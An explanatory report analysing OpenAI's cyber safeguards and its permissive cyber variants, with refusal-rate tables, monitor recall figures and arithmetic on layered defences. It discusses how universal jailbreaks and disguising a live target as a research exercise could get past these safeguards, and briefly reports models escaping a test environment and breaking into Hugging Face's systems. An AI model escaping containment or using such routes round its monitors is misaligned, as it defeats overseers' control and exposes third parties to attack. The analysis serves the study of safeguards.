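# Whether general-purpose safeguards suffice for specialised dual-use AI models

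## What are standard safeguards, and what makes a variant specialised?

Companies that develop large AI models release most of them to the general public with standard protections against misuse. Some also make specialised variants, which are versions of the same models with extra training or fewer restrictions for one field of work, available only to approved customers. Most variants so far are for cybersecurity. A developer that makes both has to decide whether its standard protections are enough for the public model and whether they would be enough for the variant. OpenAI gave different answers to those two questions on April 14, 2026.

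On that day OpenAI launched GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its general-purpose model GPT-5.4 trained to be more permissive, meaning that it refuses fewer security requests. In the announcement, *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI said it believed that the safeguards then in use "sufficiently reduce cyber risk enough to support broad deployment of current models". It expected versions of these safeguards to suffice for upcoming, more powerful models. But it said that models explicitly trained for cybersecurity work and made more permissive would need "more restrictive deployments and appropriate controls".

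The first claim rested on a fairly short record. GPT-5.4 dates from March 2026, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes it as the first general-purpose model with protections designed for what the company calls High cyber capability (defined below). A coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, already had an earlier form of those protections. The claim about upcoming models was a forecast, and the announcement contains no test results to support it.

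### Dual use

OpenAI separated the two cases because it regarded cyber capabilities as "inherently dual-use", so that the risk depends on the user and the level of access as well as on the model. A capability is dual-use when it serves both legitimate and harmful purposes. The standard example is a proof-of-concept exploit, a short program that demonstrates that an attacker can use a given software flaw to break in. A company that has just patched its servers can run one to confirm that the attack no longer works, while a criminal could use the same program against companies that have not patched.

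OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes responses to a request for a program that exploits a published flaw in React Server Components, software for building websites. For an ordinary user of GPT-5.5, either the system flagged the chat as a possible cybersecurity risk or the model declined to write the exploit and offered safer help, such as a scanner that checks which version a server is running. For a user whom OpenAI had vetted as a defender, GPT-5.5 wrote a deliberately vulnerable test server, a working exploit and a page of instructions. The two cases differed in who was asking and what they would do with the answer, neither of which can be seen in the text of the request.

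Refusals therefore also hinder defenders. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models, not only OpenAI's. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) had already conceded that no system can guarantee to prevent all misuse in cybersecurity without severely hampering defensive work. Specialised variants exist because of this trade-off between preventing misuse and supporting defence.

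### The layers of a standard safeguard stack

Developers use several layers of safeguards, hoping that another will stop a harmful request if it gets past one. Following a request through these layers is the easiest way to see how they work together.

The first safeguard is refusal training, in which the developer teaches the model to decline requests that would enable clear abuse or to answer them in a safer form. GPT-5.5, for example, offered a version scanner instead of an exploit. Refusal training changes the model's weights, the numerical parameters that training adjusts, so its effect is present wherever the model runs and whoever uses it.

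The next layer consists of classifiers, automated detectors that look for signs of misuse and are separate from the model's own decision to answer. Some read the prompt or the answer. Others, called activation classifiers, inspect the model's internal activity while it is producing text, as OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains. OpenAI added activation classifiers against cyber abuse with its GPT-5.6 models in the summer of 2026. According to Cyber Security News, the real-time classifiers for those models evaluate an answer as the model generates it, and they can pause it partway and send the flagged content to a larger reasoning model for review. Depending on the result, the developer's system may block the output or pass the prompt to a safer or less capable model. The first two layers overlap in time, so the ordinary user in the React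 example might see either a warning from the system or a refusal from the model.

The last layer is account-level review, which compares signals across conversations to tell persistent abuse from legitimate research. A run of requests over several weeks for stolen credentials and ways to avoid detection is much stronger evidence of abuse than a single question about an exploit, which students and security staff ask all the time. Some of this detection happens offline, after the model has answered. OpenAI then uses automated and human review to decide on enforcement, taking account of severity and repeat behaviour. What the company learns about an account can also change the first layer. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), its later model Astra refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that the company rates as higher risk.

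All this is aimed at harmful users. OpenAI also runs monitors for a different problem, in which the model takes actions that nobody authorised.

The layers outside the model are system-level safeguards. A developer can switch off a classifier for one customer and leave it on for everybody else, but relaxing refusal training for one customer requires serving them a different model or training the model to treat approved users differently. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 survey by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, makes a similar distinction, classing training-data filtering and later safety training as model-level safeguards, and monitoring and access control as deployment-level ones. Since access control is itself a safeguard under this classification, a developer that loosens its classifiers for verified users is exchanging one safeguard for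 another.

### Three ways to make a variant

The simplest way to make a variant is to remove some of the system-level safeguards and leave the weights unchanged. OpenAI did this in August 2026 with GPT-5.6 Sol, then its leading general-purpose model, through an access tier called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) is slightly inconsistent about how many safeguards the tier removes. It describes the tier in one place as having safeguards "tailored to authorized defensive security work", and in another as removing the guardrails that screen cybersecurity requests. Either way, GPT-5.6 Sol itself still refuses some requests under Daybreak Blue, such as to carry out a penetration test (a simulated attack) on a system in live use.

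A developer can also retrain the model to refuse less. GPT-5.5-Cyber, from May 2026, is a fairly clear example. OpenAI wrote that it had trained this first preview mainly to be more permissive on security tasks, and did not intend it to be significantly more capable than GPT-5.5. To show the difference, OpenAI asked both models to run the React exploit against a live target. GPT-5.5 declined, even for a vetted defender, and suggested a way to check systems the user owned. GPT-5.5-Cyber built the attack workflow and used it to compromise a local test server.

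One of OpenAI's internal tests suggests that retraining a model can change its behaviour much more than removing its outer filters. The test measures how often a model completes requests for advanced work such as developing chains of exploits or bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its standard safeguards and 2.0% under Daybreak Blue, while the retrained GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. For requests of this kind, then, nearly all the refusals came from the model itself, and removing the outer filters made almost no difference. The filters are still useful, mainly when someone has tricked the model into answering, but this test appears to use plain requests.

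The third method is to train the model to do the work better. GPT-5.6-Cyber was also trained this way, on tasks such as finding zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about. The gains were uneven, and the general-purpose model still did better on some tests.

One product may combine these methods, as GPT-5.6-Cyber does, and announcements do not always make clear which ones a developer has used. OpenAI said that GPT-5.4-Cyber "enables new capabilities", such as binary reverse engineering (working out what a program does from its compiled form, without the source code). That could mean that the model had learned a new skill, or that it had stopped refusing to use one it already had. The access programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, added to the confusion because it covered both the new model and looser filters on existing ones. The software developer Simon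 Willison called the announcement "difficult to follow" in a blog post on the day of the launch (Willison (2026)).

Restricted access does not by itself make a model a specialised variant. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the company first released the GPT-5.6 models in June 2026 to only a small group of trusted partners, at the US government's request. The models were still general-purpose, and OpenAI planned to make them generally available within weeks.

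The distinction between methods matters because each one undermines a different part of the evidence behind the original release. If the developer only removes filters, its measurements of the model's capabilities still hold, but its tests of the complete safeguard stack no longer apply. If it retrains the model to refuse less, its tests of the model's own refusals are also out of date. If it trains the model to be more capable, it has to measure again how dangerous the model could be.

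### High and Critical

OpenAI makes that last measurement against two levels set out in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which governs how it handles models capable of severe harm. The framework counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. A finding that safeguards are sufficient under the framework applies only to harm on that scale. The model could still help an ordinary thief, although OpenAI says its safeguards also address many lesser harms.

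A model has High cyber capability if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It might do so by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. (A hardened target is one whose owners have taken serious steps to secure it.) OpenAI may not release a High model until its safeguards sufficiently minimise the associated risk.

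A model reaches the Critical level if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that, when equipped with tools, it can find and develop working zero-day exploits of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. The second is that it can devise and execute novel attack strategies against hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI requires safeguards for Critical models during development as well as before release, and commits to halting further development until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate. OpenAI summarises the difference between the levels by saying that High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while Critical capability could open up new ones.

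The boundary between High and Critical leaves much to judgement because the definitions use words like "reasonably" and "many". OpenAI's paraphrases have also varied. In December 2025 it said High covers models that can develop working zero-day remote exploits against well-defended systems, which sounds closer to the framework's definition of Critical than of High.

OpenAI's ratings of two models help show where the line between High and Critical falls. It rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High, and reported in the system card for that model family that Sol could find vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits but could not carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks on hardened targets. Astra built a complete chain of exploits that broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. On September 1, 2026, it became the first model that OpenAI designated as Critical.

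GPT-5.6-Cyber received the same rating as GPT-5.6 Sol, High and below Critical, although one completes nearly all of the advanced requests in OpenAI's test and the other refuses nearly all of them. The Next Web concluded that the framework governs capability and "does not govern who gets the keys". That is a fair description of the levels, but the framework also requires a decision about safeguards before a High model is released, and limits on access can count towards that decision. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the 2025 version, found this requirement weak because the sections on safeguards specify almost nothing about how much assurance the safeguards must provide, and concluded that the document "isn't much of a commitment".

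OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise the framework. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company thought the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building. OpenAI still used the 2025 definitions when it rated Astra two weeks later.

### System cards

The public learns about these ratings mainly from system cards, the reports a developer publishes on a model's capabilities, risks and safeguards. A card usually describes the tests the developer ran before release. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI listed its own safety evaluations, red-teaming (attempts to defeat the safeguards) aimed at cybersecurity and biology, and feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners. Most of the results came from offline tests, so they are only indirect evidence of how the model behaves with real users.

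Developers also amend their published system cards. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that observing no failures in its alignment tests did not establish that the model was reliable across settings.

Developers do not always publish a system card when they release a model. OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber to approved customers on August 10, 2026 with a launch post that gave the High rating and some benchmark results, and said a system card would follow "at a later date". Three months later, the launch page for the model's successor, *GPT‑6 Cyber*, linked to a system card from the start.

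## How do developers decide that standard safeguards are enough?

In July 2026 OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to the general public. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) includes a summary of the internal report that informed this decision. The family consists of Sol, the most capable model, the cheaper Terra, and Luna, the fastest. OpenAI treats all three as High in cybersecurity and also in biology and chemistry, so under its own framework it had to show that their safeguards were sufficient before release. Its argument runs in five steps:

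1. Measure what the model can do without safeguards.
2. Describe how someone could use those abilities to cause severe harm.
3. Place barriers along that path.
4. Test the barriers by trying to defeat them.
5. Judge whether the remaining risk is low enough.

Developers test the model and its safeguards to get measurements. Their description of how harm would happen is largely a forecast, and they rely on it to choose where to put the safeguards. Managers decide whether to accept the remaining risk.

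### Measuring the model without its safeguards

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, testers should approximate everything an attacker could get out of a model. They use the model's most powerful settings and the best available scaffolds, which are programs that give a model tools and keep it working through long tasks. They also use a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds, which they may have to make just for the test.

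Refusals would make capability tests understate what a model can do. A model that refuses to write an exploit scores zero on that question even if it is able to write one, and an attacker with a good jailbreak would still get the exploit. For the same reason, OpenAI stopped checking its safeguards by rerunning capability tests on the protected model, an approach it called "flawed" in 2025. It now assesses each safeguard more directly.

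Most of the capability tests are automated, with a preset score that indicates the model may have reached High or Critical. OpenAI can add slower studies, such as laboratory work or testing by outside experts. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, which also considers how reliable the tests are, so a score above the preset level does not settle the rating. OpenAI treats the results of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do, because people keep finding better ways to use a model after its release.

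### Describing the path to harm

A threat model is an account of who might cause harm, how they would do it and what is stopping them now. In its threat model for GPT-5.6, OpenAI concentrated on three kinds of cyberattack: breaking into the control systems of factories or infrastructure, exploiting a flaw in widely used software that lets malicious code spread by itself from machine to machine, and carrying out a multi-billion-dollar intrusion into international banking systems.

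OpenAI considered mid-tier states, cyberterrorist groups and criminal organisations as possible attackers. It judged that they currently lack some of the skill, capacity, equipment or money needed to complete such an attack while evading defences, and the safeguards are meant to stop GPT-5.6 from providing what they lack. OpenAI also wanted to prevent people with moderate skills and few resources from attacking large numbers of poorly defended targets at random, since GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 had become noticeably better at tasks that could help them do so.

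OpenAI also designed its safeguards on the assumption that serious help with a cyberattack would take dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model. It argues that if the attacker needs a new jailbreak for each one, the quality of the model's work falls and the attacker's effort rises exponentially. It therefore worries more about universal jailbreaks, which work across many requests, than about jailbreaks for single tasks.

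Whether an attacker's effort rises exponentially with the number of exchanges depends on what happens when a jailbreak fails. Suppose an attack takes 50 exchanges and each jailbreak works nine times out of ten. If every failure forces the attacker to start again, the chance of finishing a given run is 0.9 to the power of 50, or about 0.5%, and the attacker will need about 194 runs on average. With 100 exchanges, the average would be more than 37,000 runs. But if the attacker can rephrase the failed request and carry on, the 50 exchanges will take about 56 attempts in total. OpenAI's claim therefore holds only if failure sets the attacker back substantially, for example through the loss of an account. A universal jailbreak also removes most of the difficulty, because the same method works at every step.

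OpenAI makes a similar assumption in its threat model for biology. It expects that someone trying to make a biological weapon would need repeated, tailored help with troubleshooting, so frequent refusals and bans would slow them down. OpenAI worked with outside experts to describe the stages of acquiring or modifying a respiratory virus, but it presents the claim about troubleshooting as a hypothesis. Nobody can fully test that claim without watching real attackers, so the evidence is mostly expert opinion.

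### The barriers around GPT-5.6

OpenAI first trained the models to refuse requests that break its safety policy. The policy lets ordinary users get help with security education, debugging and finding flaws in code, as long as a person leads the work. It prohibits developing advanced malware and spreading it indiscriminately. It also prohibits some riskier dual-use work, such as having the model search for vulnerabilities by itself over long periods, or chain exploits together against other people's live systems.

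In tests of this cybersecurity training, Sol scored 0.981 on prompts from real use and 0.998 on artificial ones, compared with 0.928 and 0.975 for GPT-5.5. In biology, Sol scored lower than GPT-5.5 on avoiding unsafe answers to the most severe requests (0.943 compared with 0.958) but higher on answering harmless requests (0.989 compared with 0.917). OpenAI had to either accept somewhat less safety in the model's own answers or rely on other safeguards to compensate.

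A monitoring system then scans every conversation in two stages. A fast classifier checks whether the content concerns cybersecurity or dangerous biology and chemistry. If it does, a second model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoner, identifies the type of threat the answer would pose and blocks the answer if the risk is high. Sol and Terra also have activation classifiers, which read the model's internal activity. This activity differs between models, so OpenAI trains a separate set of classifiers for each. That is one reason a safeguard for a general-purpose model may not work on a retrained variant.

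The monitors enforce stricter limits than the model's training does. They block users outside the trusted access programme from doing large-scale automated vulnerability research and from developing exploit chains. In biology, they can block help troubleshooting an experiment on a respiratory virus.

OpenAI measured the monitoring system's recall, the share of high-risk cases in a test set that it flags. Recall was 94.8% for biology and 80.6% for cybersecurity, so the system missed nearly one in five of the high-risk cyber cases. OpenAI deliberately made the test set difficult, with many borderline cases, so the system may well do better on ordinary traffic. But a careful attacker would try to make requests look borderline.

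Account enforcement gives OpenAI another chance to catch what the monitors miss. When an account reaches a certain level of risk, for instance by repeatedly trying to chain exploits, OpenAI can watch it more closely, block more of its requests, ban it, or invite the user to apply for trusted access. Companies that build products on GPT-5.6 can attach an identifier to each of their users, which lets OpenAI act against one person without cutting off the whole product. OpenAI concedes that account enforcement is "a coarse tool" and will sometimes flag defenders.

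Trusted access gives those defenders another route, although OpenAI still monitors their use and blocks the most dangerous categories. This matters to the argument for public release because OpenAI can be stricter with the public when professionals have this alternative.

### The tenfold increase in blocking

OpenAI reports that Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. This figure measures how much activity the safeguards block, not how much harm they prevent.

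Suppose that 100 out of a million requests come from attackers. The old safeguards block 200 requests, 60 of them from attackers. The new ones block 2,000, 80 of them from attackers. Blocking has increased tenfold, but the number of attackers' requests that get through has only halved, from 40 to 20, while the number of legitimate requests blocked has risen from 140 to 1,920. These numbers are invented, and the real ones could be much better or worse. The tenfold figure doesn't show which, because it doesn't include how many of the blocked requests were malicious or how many malicious requests got through.

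OpenAI acknowledges that the new safeguards create friction for harmless users, and describes them as a deliberately conservative starting point that it will adjust as it learns from real use. Its reasoning monitor performed about as well in offline tests as it had for GPT-5.5, so much of the increase probably comes from blocking more kinds of activity, or sending more of it for review, rather than from more accurate classification of each case.

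Correctly blocking a request does not necessarily prevent an attack. The attacker may rephrase the request or turn to another company's model, and some attacks would have failed anyway. OpenAI also offers blocked users an easy way to retry the prompt on a less capable model, so a block may change which model answers without ending the attempt. That is reasonable if the danger lies in Sol's extra abilities.

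### Do the layers add up?

OpenAI describes its set of safeguards as "more than the sum of its parts". A simple calculation shows what this depends on.

If three barriers each stop 90% of harmful attempts and fail independently, meaning that getting past one makes it no easier to get past the next, then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of attempts get through all three. But if one method can defeat all three barriers at once, and it works in 5% of attempts, then those 5% get through, along with 0.1% of the other 95%. The total is about 5.1%, roughly fifty times as much as before, even though each barrier still works just as well against ordinary attempts.

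The next table gives the result for some possible improvements.

| Safeguards | Attempts that get through |
|---|---:|
| Three independent barriers, each stopping 90% | 0.1% |
| The same barriers, but one method defeats all three in 5% of attempts | 5.1% |
| Three stronger barriers, each stopping 99%, with the same 5% shared failure | 5.0% |
| The original barriers, with the shared failure down to 1% | 1.1% |
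| The original barriers and 5% shared failure, plus a fourth barrier that stops 90% of whatever remains | 0.5% |

Developers gain much more by finding and fixing the method that defeats all the existing barriers, or by adding a barrier that works on a different principle, than by cutting the existing barriers' failure rates tenfold, which hardly helps. Account review could be such a barrier, because an attacker who fools every automated check on a message may still leave a suspicious pattern over several weeks. But it works only if it happens before the attacker finishes and the attacker cannot easily return under another name.

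The 5% is an assumption for this example, but shared failures do happen. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards in every round of its testing. OpenAI worked to fix the jailbreaks the institute reported, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. The real rate of shared failure also changes over time. It could rise if a jailbreak known to one person starts circulating among criminals, who might use it in many more attempts until the developer fixes it.

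OpenAI's published figures offer some evidence that different checks can miss many of the same cases. Its monitoring system caught 74.9% of high-risk cybersecurity cases when examining prompts and 79.8% when examining answers. If the two checks missed cases independently, together they would catch about 95%, but OpenAI's overall figure was 80.6%, barely higher than for answers alone. OpenAI does not define "overall", but it most likely counts a case if either check caught it, since the figure is higher than both of the others. For biology, the two checks would together catch 98.7% if their misses were independent, and the overall figure was 94.8%. Some overlap is unsurprising because both checks use the same kind of monitor. Refusal training and account review may overlap less with the monitors, but OpenAI does not report a measurement of that.

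Some layers also work in sequence and do not multiply protection, so they should be counted as one barrier even if a diagram shows two. The safety reasoner reviews a conversation only if the fast classifier flags it first. If each catches 90% of the harmful cases that reach it, together they catch only 81%. The arrangement is still sensible, because running the slower model on everything would be expensive and the second review reduces false alarms.

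OpenAI trained its model's biology refusals separately from its classifiers and offline safeguards to "decorrelate" them, so that they would be less likely to fail together. This should help, but it cannot guarantee independence, because a request that hides its purpose well could mislead the model, the classifier and a human reviewer for the same reason.

### The decision to release

OpenAI requires safeguards for High models to "sufficiently minimize" the risk. To show that they do, staff first compile a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the proposed release could lead to severe harm and the safeguards against each. The report also covers how well the safeguards work, how much risk remains and any important limits of the evidence.

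The framework allows OpenAI to make three kinds of claim about malicious users: that they will be unable to get the harmful help out of the model, that monitoring will stop them before they do too much damage, or that the people with access will not use the model in this way. OpenAI must make at least one such claim for every plausible known route to severe harm. The first kind is much harder to make for a variant that refuses little, so OpenAI has to rely more on the other two.

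The Safety Advisory Group can then recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose changes, which may include releasing the model under different conditions. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can make decisions without the group's participation. A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision.

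The framework does not define "sufficiently" with a number. Under the framework, staff must choose how to measure each safeguard and what level it must reach, but OpenAI did not publish these levels for GPT-5.6. The system card gives the cyber monitors' recall as 80.6%, but readers cannot tell whether OpenAI required 70% or 90%. The public summary also leaves out details that could help attackers. That is a fair reason to withhold some of the evidence, but it means outsiders cannot repeat the final step of the argument.

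In the system card, OpenAI also argues that broad access to dual-use cyber capabilities currently does more good than harm, since its tests suggest that the models are better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them in real attacks. This argument is separate from the claim that the safeguards have made the risk small, and it could justify a release even if some misuse got through. But it could stop being true fairly quickly, and OpenAI warns that the defenders' opportunity may narrow as offensive capabilities improve.

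The standard can also change with competitors' behaviour. OpenAI considers the risk that other companies' models already pose. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must rigorously confirm the facts, publicly acknowledge the change, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk, and remain more protective than the other developer. This is somewhat reasonable, because one company's safeguards achieve less when attackers can easily use another company's model. But whether safeguards count as sufficient then depends partly on what other developers have released, so a model could pass without becoming any safer.

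OpenAI expects most releases to reuse existing safeguards with little new testing. A release needs a new assessment if it could plausibly reach a capability threshold and no existing Safeguards Report addresses the resulting risks. This can happen when the model changes or when OpenAI changes how people can use it, such as by letting customers retrain it. Models that OpenAI fine-tunes from one below High ordinarily need no extra measures, unless there is reason to think that their capabilities have grown significantly. This exemption does not cover a cyber variant of GPT-5.6, because GPT-5.6 is already High. If it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the Safety Advisory Group decides.

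Other developers follow broadly similar procedures, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists features that such policies share, including plans to test models in ways that do not underestimate their capabilities, set conditions for halting development, and arrange internal and external oversight. The companies also borrow from one another. OpenAI notes that its capability and safeguard reports parallel Anthropic's policy. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet EU and California law, draws on METR's original proposal for responsible scaling policies.

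METR stresses that each policy nevertheless manages risk differently. Two companies can both test a model thoroughly, review its safeguards and consult a committee, and still disagree about how much risk is acceptable. OpenAI's approval of a model is therefore weak evidence that the model would satisfy Anthropic's or Google DeepMind's rules.

### Safety cases

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a more demanding way to set out arguments of this kind. It defines safety cases, which other safety-critical industries already use, as "comprehensive, structured, evidence-based arguments about risk". OpenAI thinks developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from scores on its attempts at tasks. Ideally, this documentation would be a full safety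 case. OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and admits that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of AI capability brings new and complex behaviour.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, added safety cases to the company's account of how it controls models from training to release. A model must now pass a safety review before it moves from research to everyday use by employees, and another before it is released to the public. Each review covers the model and its safeguards. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence falls short. The company had tightened its requirements after models escaped from a test environment in July and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a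 platform for sharing AI models.

The safeguards differ at each stage, so the evidence that they are enough has to differ too. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolating and monitoring the model, since it cannot yet be confident that it will behave as intended. Employees then use the model outside that isolation, where it can reach the internet and the company's source code, so its own behaviour matters more. After public release, OpenAI must also guard against people who try to make the model cause harm. It relies on the model's training, classifiers and investigations after the fact, and it counts restricted access to its cyber and life-science models among the protections.

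A Safeguards Report already has to match routes to harm with safeguards, so a safety case for misuse mainly adds a requirement that the developer connect the evidence to the conclusion and state its assumptions. For example, a developer who claimed that three barriers let through only 0.1% of attempts would have to give evidence that the barriers fail independently. A reviewer could then challenge that assumption directly, though someone would still have to decide how much evidence was enough. OpenAI's September guidelines cover training and models that act against their developers' intentions, but they don't explain how to make a safety case about customers who misuse a released model. When it published them, OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

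## What changes when a model is trained for cybersecurity work?

OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber, GPT-5.5-Cyber and GPT-5.6-Cyber between April and August 2026. It built each one on a general-purpose model that the public could already use. All three refuse less than the models they came from, but OpenAI added very different amounts of new skill to them.

### Three variants in four months

OpenAI described GPT-5.4-Cyber as "purposely fine-tuned for additional cyber capabilities" and as having fewer restrictions. (Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set of examples.) It named only one new capability, binary reverse engineering, and published no scores comparing the variant with GPT-5.4. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4-Cyber model for vetted security pros* (2026) reported, based on OpenAI's account, that the standard version lacked this capability.

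The specialised training may not have given GPT-5.4-Cyber much new skill at binary reverse engineering. Three weeks later, OpenAI listed that work among the tasks approved defenders could do with ordinary GPT-5.5 once it had loosened the classifiers for them. GPT-5.5 is a newer model and may simply have been better at the work. But OpenAI also includes reverse-engineering puzzles in the hacking contests it uses to test its general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 presumably had some of the skill already. GPT-5.4-Cyber was certainly more permissive, but it is unclear whether it was much more capable.

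OpenAI has released two models under the name GPT-5.5-Cyber. It trained the first, a preview released on May 7, mainly to refuse less. On June 22 it replaced the preview with a full version that was "both more permissive and more capable", according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) compares the full version with GPT-5.5 on three benchmarks. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known vulnerabilities, GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 85.6% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%. On SEC-bench Pro, which tests whether a model can find flaws in complex software, the scores were 69.8% and 63.1%.

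The gap was widest on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working exploit. GPT-5.5-Cyber succeeded on 39.5% of the tasks, about one and a half times GPT-5.5's 25.95%. Some of that gain could come from GPT-5.5-Cyber refusing less often, and OpenAI did not report how often GPT-5.5 refused. Still, OpenAI presented the June version as a more capable model, which it had not done in May.

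The claim in May that GPT-5.5-Cyber added little capability was therefore out of date within seven weeks, although the name had not changed. This could happen again, because OpenAI's developer page *GPT-5.6 Cyber* describes that name as an alias for the company's most advanced purpose-trained cyber models, which would let OpenAI use the same name for a newer model.

OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber, released on August 10, both to refuse less and to be better at finding flaws and developing exploit chains, in which an attacker combines several flaws to get past successive defences.

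### The completion test

OpenAI's internal test, the Advanced Cybersecurity Completion Rate, measures the share of requests to which a model responds. The requests cover exploit chains, login bypasses, privilege escalation (gaining more control over a system than an account should have) and other advanced work. Sol refused nearly all of them, GPT-5.6-Cyber refused almost none, and GPT-5.5-Cyber scored between the two.

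| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with system-level cyber guardrails removed (Daybreak Blue) | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95.0% |

In one example OpenAI published, a user asked for a tool that bypasses an operating system's protection for stored passwords and decrypts browser data, without giving a purpose or mentioning permission. Sol refused with and without the guardrails, and so did GPT-5.5-Cyber, but GPT-5.6-Cyber answered. Either a thief or a tester hired to imitate an intruder might need such a tool. In May, OpenAI had listed credential theft among the activities it would keep blocking for approved users of GPT-5.5.

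These percentages measure willingness to respond. An exploit that fails presumably still counts as a response, so the 95.0% is not a success rate for attacks. OpenAI also chose kinds of work that Sol tends to refuse, so the 2.0% does not mean that Sol is nearly useless to defenders. OpenAI recommends Daybreak Blue to most defenders for jobs such as reviewing code and analysing malware.

Sol's scores with and without the guardrails differ by only half a percentage point, so its refusals here probably come almost entirely from its own training. In a test of 200 requests, that gap would be one extra answer. OpenAI did not say how many requests it used, so the true effect of removing the guardrails could be close to zero.

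The guardrails may still be useful. If the model itself refuses a request, removing the guardrails won't produce an answer, however good they are. To measure what the guardrails do on their own, OpenAI would have to run the same test with them around a model that answers those requests, such as GPT-5.6-Cyber. It has not published that result.

The rise from 57.3% to 95.0% has a larger effect on whole jobs than on single requests, because advanced security work usually takes several requests. Suppose a job needs five requests and each refusal is independent of the others. GPT-5.5-Cyber would complete all five without refusing about 6% of the time, and GPT-5.6-Cyber about 77% of the time. Real refusals are not independent, and users can rephrase, but this compounding helps explain why security researchers had complained to OpenAI about persistent refusals from the earlier variant. The difference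 between the two models also means that OpenAI's experience with one cyber variant may be a poor guide to the next.

### What the extra training improved

The refusal rate changed the most in the August launch, and The Next Web treated it as the number that mattered. The effects on capability were mixed. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better than Sol on two of the four tests that OpenAI described and worse on the other two.

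One of the tests on which GPT-5.6-Cyber did better was ExploitGym. According to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 system card, this benchmark has 869 challenges drawn from ordinary programs, the Linux kernel and V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model starts with an input that already triggers the flaw and gets no credit for partial progress towards an exploit. GPT-5.6-Cyber also did better on an internal test of finding new vulnerabilities. OpenAI gave each model the current release of an open-source project and asked for proof-of-concept exploits with the greatest possible impact and a technical write-up. It then graded the severity of the findings and how accurately the model had judged it.

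Sol did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber on a test of finding and reporting vulnerabilities. OpenAI gave the model an open-ended instruction to find flaws in a project known to contain one, and awarded points for severe, actionable findings, a working demonstration and a high-quality report. OpenAI believes that GPT-5.6-Cyber lost points because its reports were sometimes shorter and less detailed. If so, the variant may be just as good at finding flaws. The missing detail would matter to maintainers, who need it to fix the software, but not to attackers, who have no use for a report.

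Sol also outperformed GPT-5.6-Cyber on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can develop known flaws in the V8 engine into full exploits. OpenAI considers this harder than ExploitGym because more of the engine's defences stay on and the model gets less information about the flaw. In the standard setting of 300 turns, or steps, Sol performed best while using fewer tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes). The gap narrowed when OpenAI allowed 600 turns. GPT-5.6-Cyber tends to reason at greater length than Sol, so it is probably disadvantaged by a turn limit, which real attackers and testers can set as high as they are willing to pay for.

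Sol was the best model at building exploits on ExploitBench, which is odd because it completed only 2.0% of the requests for exploit chains and similar work in the completion test. OpenAI ran Sol under Daybreak Blue in both tests and does not explain the difference. The most likely reason is that ExploitBench looks like research, with a known flaw, a contained environment and the usual debugging tools, while the completion test consists of blunt requests like the one about stored passwords. If so, Sol's refusals depend heavily on how a task looks, and an attacker who could disguise a real target as an exercise might get Sol to do much more than it did in the completion test.

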